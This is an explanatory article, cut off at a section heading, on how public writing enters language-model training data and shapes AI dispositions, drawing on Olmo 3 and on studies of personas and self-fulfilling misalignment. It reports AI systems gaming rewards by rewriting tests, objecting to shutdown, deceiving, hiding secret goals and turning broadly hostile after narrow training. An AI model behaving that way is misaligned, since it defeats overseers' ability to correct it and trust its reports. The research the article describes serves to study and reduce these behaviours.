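# Human writing as a channel that carries present culture and values into AI systems

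## How does human writing get into an AI system?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as the start of a sentence, a question or a page of code, and produces a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that their developers have trained further, so that the continuation reads like a reply from a helpful assistant. Developers build a model from a corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words. Most of it is writing by people for other people, such as news reports, recipes, forum arguments, sermons, court judgments and programming manuals.

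A model learns from its training text how people argue and what they approve of, so what people publish today may influence how AI systems behave years from now. Researchers have started to test this by training models on different mixtures of text, and a few writers already publish with future models in mind. Nobody has settled how large the influence is or how long it lasts. Developers might erase it with later training, or it might fade as new models replace old ones. A much more capable AI might also work out its own views and set aside the ones it learned from human writing.

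Societies have long handed on their values through books, which preserve an author's words for centuries, and schools, which make a whole generation study the same few texts. Scripture depends on both exact copying and teachers who explain the words to each new generation. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) places language models in this line. It describes a model as a technology that lets people draw on what others have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries did. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. One of the paper's four authors, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues more generally on his own site that culture always passes between minds through some outward form, such as speech or diagrams, and he counts anything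 that changes that passage as a cultural technology (Shalizi, 2025). He and Henry Farrell restated the view in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which describes models as creating a social relation between users and the people who wrote the training text.

Unlike a library, a model does not generally keep its sources whole. Farrell and colleagues liken it to a compressed image, which keeps the main patterns and loses detail. They add that a model is most accurate about what appears often in its corpus and least accurate about what is rare or new. An essayist's unusual opinion is therefore less likely to be represented accurately. They also claim that language models are not agents and that making them larger will not change this. That claim is much more contested, but the point about transmission does not depend on it.

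### One essay's path from a web page to a model

Suppose a retired nurse posts a 2,000-word essay on her website, arguing that doctors should never lie to dying patients. Commercial developers publish little about their training data, so her essay's path into an AI system is easiest to follow with Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. The institute released the models along with the data and code for every stage of development, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step.

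They started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit project that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. They took 104 of its snapshots, which together held 252.6 billion documents. The last snapshot was from the end of December 2024, so if the nurse posts her essay in January 2025, only a later model could include it. If she posts it in time, software removes the menus and formatting code and keeps the plain text.

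Simple rules then remove 84.6% of the collection, leaving 38.8 billion documents. They filter out pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, documents that are too short or too long, and text full of symbols, internal repetition or common spam phrases. They also use a language detector to drop everything that is not in English, so a Welsh version of the essay would be removed.

The next step is removing duplicates, which matters to anyone who hopes to gain influence by repetition. Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact copies, leaving 12.8 billion documents. They then looked for near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version of each. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one instance of each. About 9.7 billion documents remained. If forty websites republish the nurse's essay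 word for word, it counts roughly once. Forty original replies to it would probably all stay in, since their wording differs.

Some of the surviving documents get more weight than others. One classifier, a small program that sorts text, assigns each document to one of 24 topics, and another gives it a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues trained the second classifier with chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as good examples and 30 gigabytes of general web text as bad ones. A clear explanatory essay therefore has a better chance of a high score than an allusive one, regardless of which a human reader would prefer.

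To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different blends, measured them on test questions, and calculated which blend should score best. That blend sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software and lowered the share of other topics. These may well have included medical ethics, since knowledge of it did not raise test scores. Within each topic, the team repeated high-scoring documents up to seven times and removed low-scoring ones. Raising the share of one kind of text in this way is called upsampling.

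The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2% of the number the team started with. Much of the rest was spam, copies and foreign-language pages. Other laboratories work similarly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes the same sequence of extraction, cleaning, removal of duplicates and scoring by models, applied to web data up to October 2025. The model's developers added a classifier to screen out content their policies prohibit.

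Pretraining, the first and longest training stage, works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. For each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the nurse's sentence "You must not lie to a dying patient," a half-trained model might give "man" a probability of 15% after the word "dying", "patient" 10%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). The training software then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Here the correct token is "patient", so the penalty is about 2.3. The software then shifts each of the model's billions of internal numbers, its parameters, by a tiny amount in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The next time, the model might give "patient" 10.1%.

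The model learns to predict the next token at every position in every document. This training only makes it better at predicting what people write, and no one tells it that lying to patients is wrong. To predict trillions of tokens well, it has to capture facts, styles, and what people in a given situation tend to say and do.

The nurse's essay makes up a very small share of the training data. It is about 2,700 tokens long, and Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion, so one copy is about one part in 2.2 billion. If the essay gets the maximum of seven repeats, its share rises to one part in 320 million. In the 20.7 trillion tokens that the JoyAI developers used, one copy would be one part in 7.8 billion. One text's influence shrinks as the corpus grows, which is called dilution.

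Midtraining is a shorter stage that follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. For Olmo 3 it covered 100 billion tokens. Only 22% of them came from the best-scoring part of the general web crawl, and somewhat over half were synthetic text that models had written or rewritten, mostly as mathematics, code and question-and-answer exercises. Human writing also enters this stage indirectly. The team had one model turn discussions from academic sections of the forum Reddit into multiple-choice questions, and another write questions about Wikipedia passages. Ettinger and colleagues kept small but valuable sources for midtraining because such sources might make no difference among the trillions of tokens in pretraining. One copy of the nurse's essay would be one part in 37 million of the midtraining mix, about sixty times its share in pretraining.

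These stages produce a base model, which only continues text. If someone asks it whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, it might answer, or it might carry on with four more exam questions in the same style. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Olmo 3's developers first trained it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers to the same request (preference optimisation), and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and software adjusts it toward those that score highly. Post-training the largest Olmo 3 model took about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before it. The nurse's essay isn't used directly in post-training, but the examples the developer picked can change whatever trace it left in the parameters.

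### Training, live search and written rules

Her essay can also reach a model after training has ended. A chatbot with web access can fetch the essay when a user asks a question, put its text alongside the question, and cite it in the reply. *The Bots Are Reading Along*, from the newsletter Artificial Ignorance, reports that a friend told its writer that Claude was linking to his work when people asked it about low-quality AI writing. Live search doesn't change the model's parameters, so the fetched page affects only that conversation.

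Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave and use that text in training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its model Claude, a long description of the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The company calls the document a crucial part of its training process. To get such a text into a model, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had language models write documents that discuss the constitution and stories about AIs that behave in line with it. They then trained models to predict the next token of this material, as is done with web pages, and the resulting models made fewer harmful choices in tests.

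They suspect that when the developer's own training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations from pretraining, and it probably learned much of what it expects of AIs from science fiction. The company's writers therefore compete with novelists for influence over the model, but they have an advantage because they choose both the text and how much of it the model is trained on. One of their experiments used 14 million tokens of stories, about 5,000 times the length of the nurse's essay.

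Any lasting effect that ordinary people's writing has on an AI system comes from training on the corpus. Live search is not relevant to this effect, and written rules matter where they reinforce or override what the model learned from everyone else's writing.

### What has to be true for the influence to last

Someone who writes now to shape AI in the long run relies on five conditions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

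1. The text enters the corpus. It has to be public when a crawler passes, get through the filters, and score well enough to stay in the mix.
2. The text changes the model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to act or answer in a certain way across situations. Knowing that a nurse once argued against lying to patients is different from being less inclined to lie. There is controlled evidence that text can do this: Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models on corpora with more or less writing about AI and found that the models' choices in test scenarios differed.
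3. The change survives post-training. Tice and colleagues found that the effect shrank but remained. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small number of contrary examples in later training could override what a model had learned from a far larger body of documents.
4. The change survives into later model generations. When developers train a new base model from scratch, the nurse's essay has to pass the filters again, in a larger corpus that contains more machine-written text. Her influence could also travel indirectly, if people or older models write things that echo her.
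5. The change survives an AI that reasons for itself. Such a system might examine the views it took from its corpus and discard the ones that do not hold up. The blogger Scott Alexander suspects that it would think far past anything a single essay could add.

If each condition in this chain had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 17% of the time. The 70% figure is only an illustration, and most of the conditions are matters of degree. For example, a disposition can come through post-training at a third of its strength. Some failures also have larger effects than others. If a filter rejects the nurse's page, only one essay is lost, whereas if advanced AI sets aside whatever it absorbed from human text, every attempt to influence it by writing fails.

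People choosing among long-term projects care about how writing influences AI because a transition to far more capable AI could overtake much of what they might otherwise build, such as an endowment, an institution or a body of research. Writing takes fewer resources than these projects and can reach the AI systems themselves. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an October 2025 essay in The American Scholar on authors who write for AI, presents the value of this writing as depending on whether influence over today's models compounds or dilutes as AI improves. If it compounds, an hour of writing now could be worth more than most other uses of that hour. If it dilutes, some human influence may remain, but the alignment researcher Adam Scholl told the magazine that the amount seemed to him "rather uninspiring".

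In a middle case, the influence of a piece of writing survives post-training but later fades. It would still reach the AI systems of the next few years, which may help build the ones that follow. A writer could reasonably think that worth an afternoon's work, but it would be a weak reason to choose writing over other long-term projects. An essay that leaves no trace in later AI systems would have to be justified by its value to human readers.

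## How can predicting text give a model dispositions?

Knowing who is writing makes it easier to predict the next words. A retired nurse and a hospital's lawyer would differ in how they finish a sentence about telling patients the truth. Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text well, but what people write depends on what they know and care about, so the model comes to represent those things too.

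*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David, who has long wanted the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can't continue such a story well without representing what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call each character that a model can write in this way a persona. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators of the people in their training text.

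Models can also recognise particular writers. For *The many masks LLMs wear*, published in Understanding AI, a journalist gave 143 words from a new article by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee, to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model named Lee as the author, although the article was newer than the model. It imitated his style poorly when it tried to continue the text, perhaps because the corpus held too little of his writing. Base models are better at imitating broad, recurring types of character. If that holds generally, the nurse's essay adds a little to the model's picture of outspoken nurses but probably doesn't give it a picture of her in particular.

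At this stage the model has no fixed character. It can continue a sermon or a scam email, and the dispositions it has learned are those of the people it imitates. It gets dispositions of its own when developers train it to speak as one character nearly all the time.

### Post-training picks one character

A developer can get a rough assistant from a base model without further training. In 2021, Anthropic researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the base model answered in the same style. In early 2022, OpenAI made this behavior permanent by training a model on chats that people had written, hiring 40 contractors to rank the model's answers, and using the rankings for reinforcement learning.

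According to Marks and colleagues, this kind of training refines the model's representation of one persona, the assistant. Each example is evidence about what the assistant is like and shifts the model toward the sort of character who would give that answer.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose the base model allows for two characters behind the assistant's answers, a conscientious programmer and a malicious one, with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the conscientious one. The conscientious programmer slips an unrequested security hole into one answer in a thousand, and the malicious one does so in every second answer. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of these two rates. One training example with a security hole therefore multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer by 500, raising its probability from 1% to about 83%.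 A second example raises it above 99.9%. Real training takes many small steps and doesn't follow the rule exactly, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

Owain Evans's research group found something like this in early 2025. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The model wrote that it wished for fires and floods to wipe out humanity, and it named Hitler and Goebbels as dinner guests. Before publishing the result, Evans asked AI safety researchers to predict it, and few if any did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, which the calculation also predicts. Both programmers write the security hole when someone requests it, so the example barely changes the odds.

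Models' internal activity also provides evidence. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment, and the same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers identified the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how far the model is acting as an assistant. The axis already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training apparently moved these models toward a kind of character they had already learned from human writing.

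### Statements about the assistant

Plain statements, like example conversations, can give a model evidence about its character, and the general public can supply them. A nurse who can't add to a company's training conversations can still publish a claim about how AI assistants treat patients.

For such a claim to matter, the model has to apply it in a conversation where nobody mentions it. Using a declarative statement from training in this way is called out-of-context learning or, more often, out-of-context reasoning. In a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the training text stated in many different wordings that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had never trained on an example of Pangolin doing so.

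*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether statements can also change a disposition, rather than just a simple habit like speaking German. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request, for example by rewriting the test that was meant to check a program.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had a language model write two sets of documents in the style of pretraining text. One set describes a fictional world in which Claude always hacks its reward whenever it can. In the other, Claude never does, and following the user's intent is always the best way to earn reward. Neither set contains an example of reward hacking, and both use related terms about equally often. If training on the two sets pushes behaviour in opposite directions, the claims in the documents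 are the likely cause, since the vocabulary is similar.

Hu and colleagues then trained several base models further on one set or the other. The sets held 150 million and 92 million tokens, as much text as 55,000 and 34,000 essays the length of the nurse's. In the main test, each request tempted the model to cheat. One asked for a highly persuasive phone review based on a list of specifications, and another asked for as many high-value donors to a political campaign as possible. Before answering, the models wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad that the instructions described as hidden from oversight. A language model then judged whether the tested model had cheated, for instance by exaggerating the phone's features. The results for the two most capable models, called XL and Haiku, follow.

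| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" documents | After "Claude never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Documents that only discussed a behaviour nearly doubled it in both models, and documents that denied it lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. But the "Claude hacks" documents had no such effect on one large model, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The reassuring documents also didn't help the smallest model, which often failed to stay on task anyway.

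The bottom half of the table shows that reassuring writing about AI can have unwanted side effects. Models trained on the "Claude never hacks" documents hacked less but reasoned about reward more. Hu and colleagues think the reasoning about reward increased because some of the documents presented following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. That argument supports good behaviour, but it also portrays Claude as caring about reward.

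Realistic post-training removed most of the effect. The worst behaviours, deception and tampering with a program's tests, returned to their usual levels, except that one training variant left a small amount of extra deceptive reasoning. Ordinary reward hacking stayed slightly higher after the "Claude hacks" documents, though some of those differences may be noise. After the reassuring documents, it stayed lower with reinforcement learning but not with training on example conversations. The researchers tested these methods separately and expect that a commercial developer, who uses one after the other, would remove more of the effect.

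Another experiment suggests that the documents can still affect a model whose behaviour looks normal. The researchers trained models on example conversations until they showed almost no reasoning about reward, then moved them to a training environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat more, but those trained on the "Claude hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

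Hu and colleagues describe this work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like early results shared at a lab meeting. They also point out that the design exaggerates the effect. Every document contained the same few claims, and the documents all came at the end of pretraining, whereas a real author's claims are scattered through trillions of tokens about other things. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but it provides little evidence of how strong the effect would be with an ordinary corpus.

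Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used the same mechanism to teach a value. Their synthetic documents assert that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other species, and portray concern for animal welfare as part of competent work, without ever saying that anyone should care about animals. A small model trained on these documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, against 40% for one trained on compassionate answers to questions. The comparison overstates the benefit of documents, because the first model saw about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

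### Working back from an answer to its sources

These experiments add text and measure what changes. Influence functions instead start from one answer and estimate how much more or less likely the model would have been to give it if a particular text had appeared in training one more time. Retraining the model for every candidate text would take far too much computation, so the method approximates the result from the direction in which each text pushes the model's parameters.

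In 2023 Anthropic researchers extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one answer they studied, a model objected to a user's proposal to shut it down, saying it would like to continue existing. In a small model, the texts with the most influence on this answer mostly just shared phrases with it. In the largest model, they included science fiction about an AI with human feelings and a wish to survive. This fits the persona account, because larger models seem to draw on what a text is about, and the texts relevant to an answer about shutdown included stories about machines.

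The researchers also found that a text's influence almost disappeared when its key phrases came in the opposite order. A model that learns an association in one direction doesn't automatically learn the reverse, so Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote their documents to lead from the idea of an AI assistant to compassion for animals. An author who hopes to affect how assistants behave would therefore do better to write "an AI assistant tells patients the truth" than "telling patients the truth is a habit of good AI assistants".

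Influence functions are approximations, and the 2023 study covered models that had only been pretrained. Its results can suggest which stories a base model draws on, but not whether those stories still affect the model once the developer has finished training it as an assistant.

### The persona account and what would count against it

The three steps so far make up the persona account. Pretraining teaches a model many characters, post-training picks out and sharpens one of them, and what the corpus says about that character helps fill in the rest. Scott Alexander gave a blunt early version in Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, arguing that a model can only simulate, and that a developer who punishes it for simulating bad characters gets a model that simulates good ones.

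In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the first developers specified very little about the assistant character. ChatGPT's original hidden instructions began by describing "Assistant" as a large language model trained by OpenAI. Like an actor given only that line, the model has to invent most of the part, and nostalgebraist argues that it draws on whatever people write about language models. News stories, complaints and published transcripts of one generation of chatbots enter the training data of the next, so press coverage of earlier chatbots partly shapes the character of later ones. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that people imagine AI misbehaviour in great detail and treat the virtues they want in an AI as an afterthought.

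Marks and colleagues make the broader but more cautious claim that the assistant's traits largely explain how an AI system behaves, though they don't know how complete this explanation is. Some of their best evidence is behavior that a developer would have no reason to teach. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another case, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. It is hard to see how any reward in post-training could have produced that answer.

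This account leads to several testable predictions. Training a model on one narrow behaviour should also give it the other traits of people who behave that way. Changing the context of an example should change what the model learns from it, even if the answer stays the same. A model's internal representation of deceit should look much the same whether the assistant or a character in a novel is lying. Dangerous behaviour, if it appears, should have familiar human causes such as ambition or resentment. The evidence on insecure code supports the first two predictions, studies of model internals partly support the third, and the fourth is still a forecast.

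Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the account, and there are some possible examples. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its reasoning that it was, answered no, and then apologised and said yes. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the underlying model, which they compare to an author who makes a mistake in a character's dialogue. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic. But if it can be applied to every strange act, the account becomes difficult to refute. It would be more convincing if its supporters said in advance which strange acts they would accept as evidence against it.

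Signs that the model has goals separate from those of the assistant it plays would be a stronger challenge. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids, and let the model write the user's next words. The model made the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1% of the time, while the base model gave both outcomes about equal odds. So the assistant's preferences affected even the words the model wrote for the user. This rules out the simplest version of the account, in which the system only predicts text and the assistant is one character among many. It doesn't show a hidden agent with separate goals, since the preferences were the assistant's own.

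The account may also become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, without imitating human games, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a character learned from text. Marks and colleagues say that the account seemed to work as well at the end of 2025 as before, although post-training grew substantially that year. But nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, has the impression that assistants are becoming less coherent characters as they become more capable. Both are impressions from people who work closely with these systems, not measurements.

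### The case that rewards matter more

The rival explanation is that dispositions come mainly from what post-training rewards, and that the corpus only sets a starting point. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supervised the reward-hacking experiment, argued this in reply to nostalgebraist. He agreed with most of the essay but doubted that public discussion of misaligned AI does much to cause misalignment. His toy model has one good persona and one bad one. More discussion of misalignment in the corpus might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Post-training pushes many orders of magnitude harder, so the model ends up with the persona that post-training favours either way. He also expects the pressure from post-training to keep growing.

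By the arithmetic of the two programmers, two bits multiply the odds by four. If all the post-training examples together favour the good persona by a factor of a billion (an invented figure), a fourfold advantage for the bad one makes no practical difference. But examples can only favour the good persona where the two behave differently. The argument is therefore still serious if the bad persona behaves well in every situation that occurs in training and badly elsewhere. Both personas would then give the same answers in training, so each example would multiply the odds by 1 and leave the odds set by the corpus unchanged. One commenter on *the void* made the same point without numbers, replying that many characters can get through training without misbehaving, including some deceptive ones, and that text about misaligned models may affect which of them the developer ends up with.

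It is also unclear how closely real training follows this arithmetic. Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, expects training to depart from it so far that Hubinger's argument at best halves the worry. He suggested research on how well biases from early training hold up under later pressure.

janus raised a different problem, that post-training may hide a trait instead of removing it. The example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which in 2023 urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Suppose a later model tends to act like Sydney, and its developer penalises any mention of the name. The model might stop mentioning Sydney but still know all about it, and learn in addition that assistants conceal such things. janus thinks that the record earlier models leave in the corpus influences new ones more than any particular discussion of AI risk does.

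Rewards can also affect which persona a model adopts. Sam Marks, in the same discussion, doubted that encouraging text about AI would help much, because developers with imperfect oversight will sometimes reward bad behaviour, such as code that contains the expected test answers. Those rewards give the model evidence that the assistant has a bad character. He considered telling the model during training that such shortcuts are acceptable in that setting, so that taking them doesn't imply bad character. On this view, the corpus supplies the possible characters and rewards narrow them down, and the dispute is over how far.

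An experiment could measure how much a model's dispositions depend on its training corpus and how much on rewards. Researchers would train base models on corpora that differ only in what they say about AI assistants, then give them all identical post-training until they behave alike on the training tasks. They would test the models in situations that post-training never covered, and repeat the procedure with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. If dispositions come mostly from rewards, the differences between the models should shrink towards zero as reinforcement learning increases. If the corpus determines which character a model adopts where post-training gave no guidance, the differences should level off above zero and be largest in the situations least like the training tasks.

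Existing studies cover parts of this design, and their results are mixed. Tice and colleagues found an effect that outlasted post-training, while Baines and colleagues could override the effect they found with a few contrary examples. Hu and colleagues came closest to the decisive case, with models that behaved alike until a new environment rewarded cheating. However, they used far more text on one subject than any real corpus would contain.

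## How much does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

Tice and colleagues have run a small version of the experiment that would measure how much the corpus shapes a model. They gave every model the same post-training, without reinforcement learning. The worry behind their work is called self-fulfilling misalignment, a name the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used in a March 2025 essay. If people mostly write about AI systems that deceive their makers and resist shutdown, a model may learn that AI systems behave this way, and do the same when told that it is one. Two years before Turner's essay, Korbak and colleagues had explored building human preferences into pretraining instead of leaving them all to post-training. But Tice and colleagues describe their study as the first controlled study of how writing about AI affects a model.

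### Four models and their corpora

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, very few by commercial standards, and cost about $35,000 to train. The general web text came to 500 billion tokens, about a twelfth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and midtraining added 50 billion. One model was trained on this text unfiltered. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove writing about AI. It dropped any page that named an AI laboratory, an AI safety organisation, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "large language model", and any page that paired a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeats of pages that had passed.

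The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the mix. In one model's documents, an AI system in a high-stakes situation does what its makers would want, and in the other's it does the opposite. The documents take the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film plots. Each model got about 5.5 billion tokens of them, as much text as two million essays the length of the retired nurse's.

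To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its own successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The bad option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude drew 2,671 of the scenarios from essays, company blogs and podcasts about AI safety, and for each of these the researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind. It drew the other 1,503 from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents to match them. They used these held-out scenarios to test whether a model had learned anything more general than the situations in its documents. Every question came in eight versions, which varied the wording and the order of the options.

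The misalignment rate is the share of answers in which a model picks the action its makers would not want. The rates after post-training come from asking only the question, with no added instruction about what the model is.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, matching scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training, matching | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
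| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Picking at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model did only slightly better than chance on the matching scenarios.

### Everyday writing about AI against purpose-made text

The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models is the most relevant one for people who write about AI, because it estimates the combined effect of everything published on the subject in that corpus. The unfiltered model picked the bad option 14 points more often on the matching scenarios and 18 points more often on the held-out ones. Post-training reduced the gap to 4 or 5 points. However, the gap after post-training was 10 and 13 points when the question came with the instruction "You are an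 AI assistant", which is closer to how people use a commercial model.

Bad portrayals of AI can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because the blocklist also removed harmless pages. Tice and colleagues tuned it to miss nothing, checking it against 230 hand-labelled examples of machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted that it would remove too much. Most of the keywords that triggered it most often were technical terms such as "neural networks", and one page it flagged was a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. So the filtered model had seen almost nothing about AI, good or bad. On a separate personality test, its answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, which the researchers attributed to its having learned little about how an AI should behave. But on the scenarios, its answers moved away from chance. Perhaps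 they reflected what people in general think of lying and disobedience, though nobody has tested this.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text. The aligned-AI documents cut the base model's rate by 36 percentage points, and the improvement carried over to scenarios that no document matched. Filtering the corpus and adding the documents together brought the base rate down to 4%, but after post-training the combination was not clearly better than the documents alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because their documents often describe a system that considers the bad action, explains why it's wrong and chooses the other one, while the filtered model had seen few examples of the problem. They still think filtering could be useful for text that might help a model evade its overseers, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

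The purpose-made text was also cheap. At the researchers' price of roughly $500 per billion tokens, the supply for one model cost under $3,000. It moved the base model more than twice as far as removing all the everyday writing about AI did. If this holds for larger models, developers who dislike how people write about AI can outweigh that writing at little cost.

Good post-training may achieve about the same result without documents about aligned AI. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on ordinary Olmo models with 7 billion parameters. After the full Olmo post-training, Olmo 3 scored 15% and Olmo 2 scored 17% on the matching scenarios, against 13% for the model trained with aligned-AI documents. This isn't a clean comparison, because the Olmo models had a different and larger corpus, and Olmo 3's developers used a reinforcement-learning stage that Tice and colleagues left out. The post-training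 in the experiment may also have been weak on these scenarios, since its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users and had little on deception or power-seeking by the AI itself. Tice and colleagues give this as the reason the aligned-AI model's score rose slightly during post-training, from 9% to 13%, when it should have fallen.

The documents' effects lasted through further training on harmless material. After another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice exercises, all the models stayed near their earlier rates. But the documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow area causes broader misalignment. When the researchers trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four became broadly misaligned. The model trained on documents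 about aligned AI then recommended absolute censorship when someone asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

The added documents slightly reduced the models' ability. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when training included aligned-AI documents throughout, with the largest drops in school science (85% to 74%) and everyday physical reasoning (66% to 55%). The average fell to 46% with misaligned-AI documents, so the likely cause is the large amount of synthetic text and not its moral content. Adding documents only near the end of training lowered the average by about 2 points.

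### The strange effects of bad portrayals

In the main comparison, the misaligned-AI documents had surprisingly little effect. They raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 51% on the matching scenarios and left it at 40% on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them had a rate of 27%, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Taken alone, these results would suggest that gloomy writing about AI is harmless and possibly useful.

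Tice and colleagues draw on earlier research on toxic text to suggest an explanation for the result after post-training. A model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour seems to represent it more distinctly, so later training can find and suppress it more precisely. This fits the persona account, in which a model can know a bad character well without adopting it. The explanation doesn't account for the sharp drop in this model's misalignment rate during the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, when the share of misaligned-AI documents in its mix had not changed. The researchers checked their setup and found no obvious errors.

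Timing mattered a lot. The researchers also trained models that got their synthetic documents only late, either spread through midtraining or in an extra billion tokens of training after it. Those extra tokens included 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, about a tenth of the amount in the main experiment.

| Documents and timing | Base model, matching scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training, matching | After post-training, held-out |
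|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned-AI, during midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned-AI, after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned-AI, during midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned-AI, after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Documents about misaligned AI late in training led the two base models to prefer the bad option clearly more often than chance, even in scenarios that no document matched. Post-training brought the rates down to 46% or below, about where a model with no preference would be, but a disadvantage of about 10 points remained. So self-fulfilling misalignment does occur in these models, though here it took concentrated exposure at the end of training to produce it at full strength.

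Documents about aligned AI had the strongest effect on the base model when they came late in pretraining, but much of that effect wore off in post-training. The rate rose by 14 to 18 points, compared with 4 points when the documents ran throughout pretraining. Models may learn a lesson more deeply when it is spread over all of pretraining than when it comes only near the end. This is only a guess, because each condition had a single training run and the misaligned-AI documents show the opposite pattern.

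An essay on the open web is normally used in pretraining, scattered among unrelated pages. A given amount of text changes the base model most at the end of training, and the developer rather than the writer chooses what text is used then.

### How much weight the scenario test can bear

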